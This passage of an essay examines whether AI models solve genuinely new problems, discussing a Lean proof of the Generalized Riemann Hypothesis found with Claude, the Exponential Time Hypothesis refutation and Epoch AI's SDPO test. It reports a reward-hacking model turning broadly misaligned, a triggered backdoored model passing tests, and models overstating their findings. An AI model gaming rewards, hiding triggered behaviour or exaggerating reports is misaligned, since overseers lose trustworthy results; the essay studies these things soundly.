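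The spread is also uneven. Even the model trained on insecure code answered most questions normally, and the model with the trigger would have passed any test that left the trigger out. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Good behaviour in a familiar setting is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in an unfamiliar one, so developers need to test models on the kinds of work they will do.

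A model that reliably tries to avoid harm can still cause it in an unfamiliar situation if it lacks the competence to work out what its actions will do. A general tendency to stop and ask for help when something seems new would reduce this danger, and that tendency might generalise to many situations. But recognising that something is new also takes competence. Dietterich's insect classifier had a rule for rejecting unfamiliar objects, and it still classified a fifth of them as insects.

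## How can anyone tell whether a solved problem was new?

Testers also have to recognise what is new to a model, and they usually know less about its training than Dietterich's group knew about its insects. Testers outside the leading companies can't search the training data. Even with access, they would have to decide how far a problem is from the nearest example. They could at least count exact matches for chess positions, but there is no agreed way to measure that distance for a theorem or a research idea.

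This makes it easy to defend the view that deep networks generalise only locally, by saying that whatever a model got right must have been in distribution. Chollet could say the same about coding agents. But the claim then means only that models solve the problems they can solve, which is true of every system and person.

People who think models can handle anything can similarly blame each failure on the prompt, the harness or the difficulty of the problem. Sometimes they are right. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on unfamiliar games by changing two memory settings, but it had to rerun the test to show that the old settings had lowered the score.

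### A prediction that could fail

To be testable, the local view has to predict which problems a model will fail before anyone runs the model. A researcher could do this as follows:

1. Choose a measure of distance from known material that doesn't depend on the model's results or its internal activity.
2. Collect pairs of problems that people find equally hard, one close to the known material and one far from it.
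3. State how much worse the model should do on the distant problems, and what result would count against the view.

Suppose each group has 200 problems and the model solves 80% of the close ones. If distance made no difference, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points. A score of 50% on the distant problems would then support the local view, because its prediction could have failed. If the score were 78%, defenders of the view would have to give up either the view or the measure of distance, and they would need to make a new prediction for any new measure.

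Chollet's 2017 forecast about programming could be tested, and it turned out to be wrong. Testing his later position in the same way requires a measure of whether a solved problem was new.

### What the usual checks miss

Researchers can search known collections of text for a test question, for example by looking for any run of 13 words that it shares with a document. This catches copies but misses rewordings. "In how many ways can four children share nine identical coins?" and "Count the solutions of a + b + c + d = 9 in non-negative whole numbers" are the same problem, with the answer 220, but a search for shared phrases would not connect them. It would also wrongly match unrelated questions that share stock phrases.

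Questions written after a model's training data ends can't have been copied from that data, but they may need only a method that already existed. If someone wrote the coin question today, a model could still solve it with a formula from any textbook on counting.

A private test set hides its answers but not the type of question it contains, so practice on public ARC puzzles could prepare a model for the private ones. The set also becomes less private with use, because if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there.

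Researchers can test a model on matched versions of a task, one familiar and one unfamiliar, such as addition in base 10 and base 9. The unfamiliar version may simply be harder, though. In base 9, 7 + 5 is written 13, and most people would need a moment to work that out even if they understood the rule.

Researchers can know exactly which problems are new to a small model, because they choose what to leave out of its training data. But the results are hard to apply to large models. Shintani's tiny transformer failed almost every two-digit sum once the numbers had a leading zero, and nobody would expect GPT-5 to fail that way.

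All these checks work best on short questions. A long proof always has some familiar steps, so somebody has to read it to find out whether it contains anything new.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesised that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

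On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that was found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate checks of the code finished without errors.

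Nobody had published a proof that Claude could have copied. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had privately shared an unfinished draft months earlier, which a search of public text would have missed. But in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) describes its argument as completely different from Claude's.

Ruling out lookup leaves the question of how far the proof recombines known methods. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

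1. The hard part shows that certain weighted sums over prime powers stay below roughly √x, for every x in some arbitrarily late stretches of numbers.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually push such a sum over this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each of the zeros in question at s with one at 1 − s. A zero with real part below 1/2 would therefore have a partner above 1/2, which the second step rules out.

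The tools for the hard part also come largely from existing mathematics. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the release that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, which links number theory to other fields. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

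The best candidate for a new idea is in Alpöge's own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A known argument by Stepanov settles a similar problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. It relies on repeated roots, such as the double root of x² = 0, which one can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. Drawing on ideas from a simpler setting, Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, which means a million links when X is a trillion. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

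### Was it a new connection?

In a March 2026 interview, before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Tao said a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics.

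It is harder to tell whether the Riemann proof made a new connection. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, including human ones such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, with a spread equivalent to 12 fields used equally. It also had the highest share of links between steps that joined different fields, at 29%. But the sorting was automatic and relied on the names of files and results, and Zador is not a mathematician. A proof can also move between fields using connections that people made decades ago, many of them in the Langlands programme, so the count measures breadth better than novelty.

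It may also depend on which version of the proof one maps. Five days after the release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, which Rubinstein also checked. It was less than 1/200 the length of the original, which means that much of the first version was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had suspected this and admitted that an earlier figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. The true figure was about 60,000 pages.

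Mathematicians have so far reconstructed the familiar parts of the proof best. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a bound on a sum over primes, but does not derive the key arithmetic estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page guide similarly reduces the proof to 13 statements that it doesn't prove outright. This biases early verdicts on the proof's novelty, because experts are likely to understand first the steps that resemble what they already know. Williams thinks it is too early to tell whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

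Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. Persiflage borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, in which Alpöge found the one containing the proof. Neither comparison explains how anyone could find the proof among so many possibilities. There are about 10⁶⁷⁹⁶ ways to fill 100 lines of 40 characters from an alphabet of 50 symbols, far too many for a blind search. Claude and Alpöge must have had a strong sense of which steps were promising, much as a chess engine uses its network to choose which moves to explore. Claude presumably got that sense from training on existing mathematics, but nobody who wrote that mathematics had solved this problem.

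### How much did Alpöge contribute?

Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and chose a similar setting for the full problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) observes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. The magazine's Konstantin Kakaes also contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results, most of which came from a single prompt, as Torres reports.

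By Chollet's developer-aware standard, Alpöge's knowledge counts as part of the system, so the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Persiflage doesn't know how to judge the achievement, or how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill rather than from access to better models and more computing power.

Some of the help came from another AI. Mowshowitz's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished argument on 16 November. The OpenAI result was so recent that it was probably missing from Claude's training data. If so, Claude learned of it while working on the problem and combined it with older mathematics. Chollet says a trained network can't do this sort of recombination without search or learning at test time.

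People have described an earlier result in different ways. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude instead made progress on a related question about the zeta function. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one. Anthropic said the result was evidence that its models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Both descriptions can be right, since an idea may be new in a field and still grow out of older ones.

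### When the literature leaned the wrong way

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs exponential time, meaning at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ greater than zero.

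OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month, and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

This case also rules out the possibility that the model merely repeated a common view. Many papers in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so repeating that assumption would have led a model away from the answer. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so in that case repeating the common view would have given the right verdict, though not a proof. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the central idea was easy to reach with existing techniques once somebody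 had pointed to it.

### A training method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by David Owen and Lynette Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, reports a much worse result. They asked whether a model could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. The human-designed method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

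GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of SDPO's performance gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, and their write-ups overstated their findings.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even with prior knowledge of SDPO. That knowledge contaminates their results as a test of invention, but their failure to match SDPO's gain shows that some of the difficulty lies in making a method work rather than in thinking of it. The older models' low scores therefore can't be due entirely to the novelty of the idea.

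The company Prime Intellect found something similar when it had several models, including the same two, do AI research without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best resembled published ones. The models also differed at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results.

### Why did mathematics go so much better?

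Checkable answers are part of the explanation. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a model can't treat a flawed proof as correct. Developers can also reward a model for huge numbers of correct proofs during training. In Epoch's test, by contrast, models were able to make exaggerated claims, and they did.

But Epoch's task was checkable too, since anyone can measure how much a training method helps. Each measurement, however, costs money and is noisy. Suppose a new method is one point better on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point takes 32 runs of each method. A model can try and discard a great many proof steps for the money that one such comparison costs.

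The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams suggests instead that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Epoch's result fits Williams's suggestion slightly better, but the two cases aren't directly comparable, because Alpöge guided an internal model for months, while Epoch tested public models working independently.

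Selective reporting also makes mathematics look easier. Companies announce the theorems their models prove and seldom list the ones the models fail to prove, while Epoch chose its target in advance. But selective reporting can't explain the Riemann hypothesis, because, as Yudkowsky points out, it was the challenge people most often named beforehand as a warning sign. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035 a week before the announcement.

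Forecasters' surprise doesn't measure a problem's distance from the training data either, because they may have misjudged how hard the problem was or how good the unreleased models were. Claude's own estimate of the chance of success within a 40-day window was 0.05%.

### Would human discoveries pass?

Hardly any human discovery would count as new if using known ideas disqualified it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by proving part of a conjecture that other mathematicians had already connected to it. SDPO, the human invention in Epoch's test, combines self-distillation and policy optimisation, which both already existed. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove a conjecture in geometry, but he still thought that no human should get the credit for the solution.

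Under Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis, people also cope with novelty by recombination, so it would be inconsistent to count recombination as intelligence in people and as retrieval in machines. He can fairly ask whether the combination, or something close to it, was already in the training data.

Freeborn's use of description length suggests measuring novelty by how many bits it takes to state the new part of a proof to someone who knows the existing literature. This measure would apply equally to people and machines, but it would leave out how hard the new part was to find. The suggestion of √X theta lifts, for example, fits in one line. Picking out one idea from a million takes only about 20 bits, but testing each of the million could take a lifetime.

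Experts could estimate both quantities by reading proofs by people and AI systems without knowing which was which, marking the steps they could not have predicted, and guessing how long each step would have taken them to find. Someone would first have to rewrite all the proofs in the same style, because experts could otherwise tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a proof with 76,000 lines of Lean.
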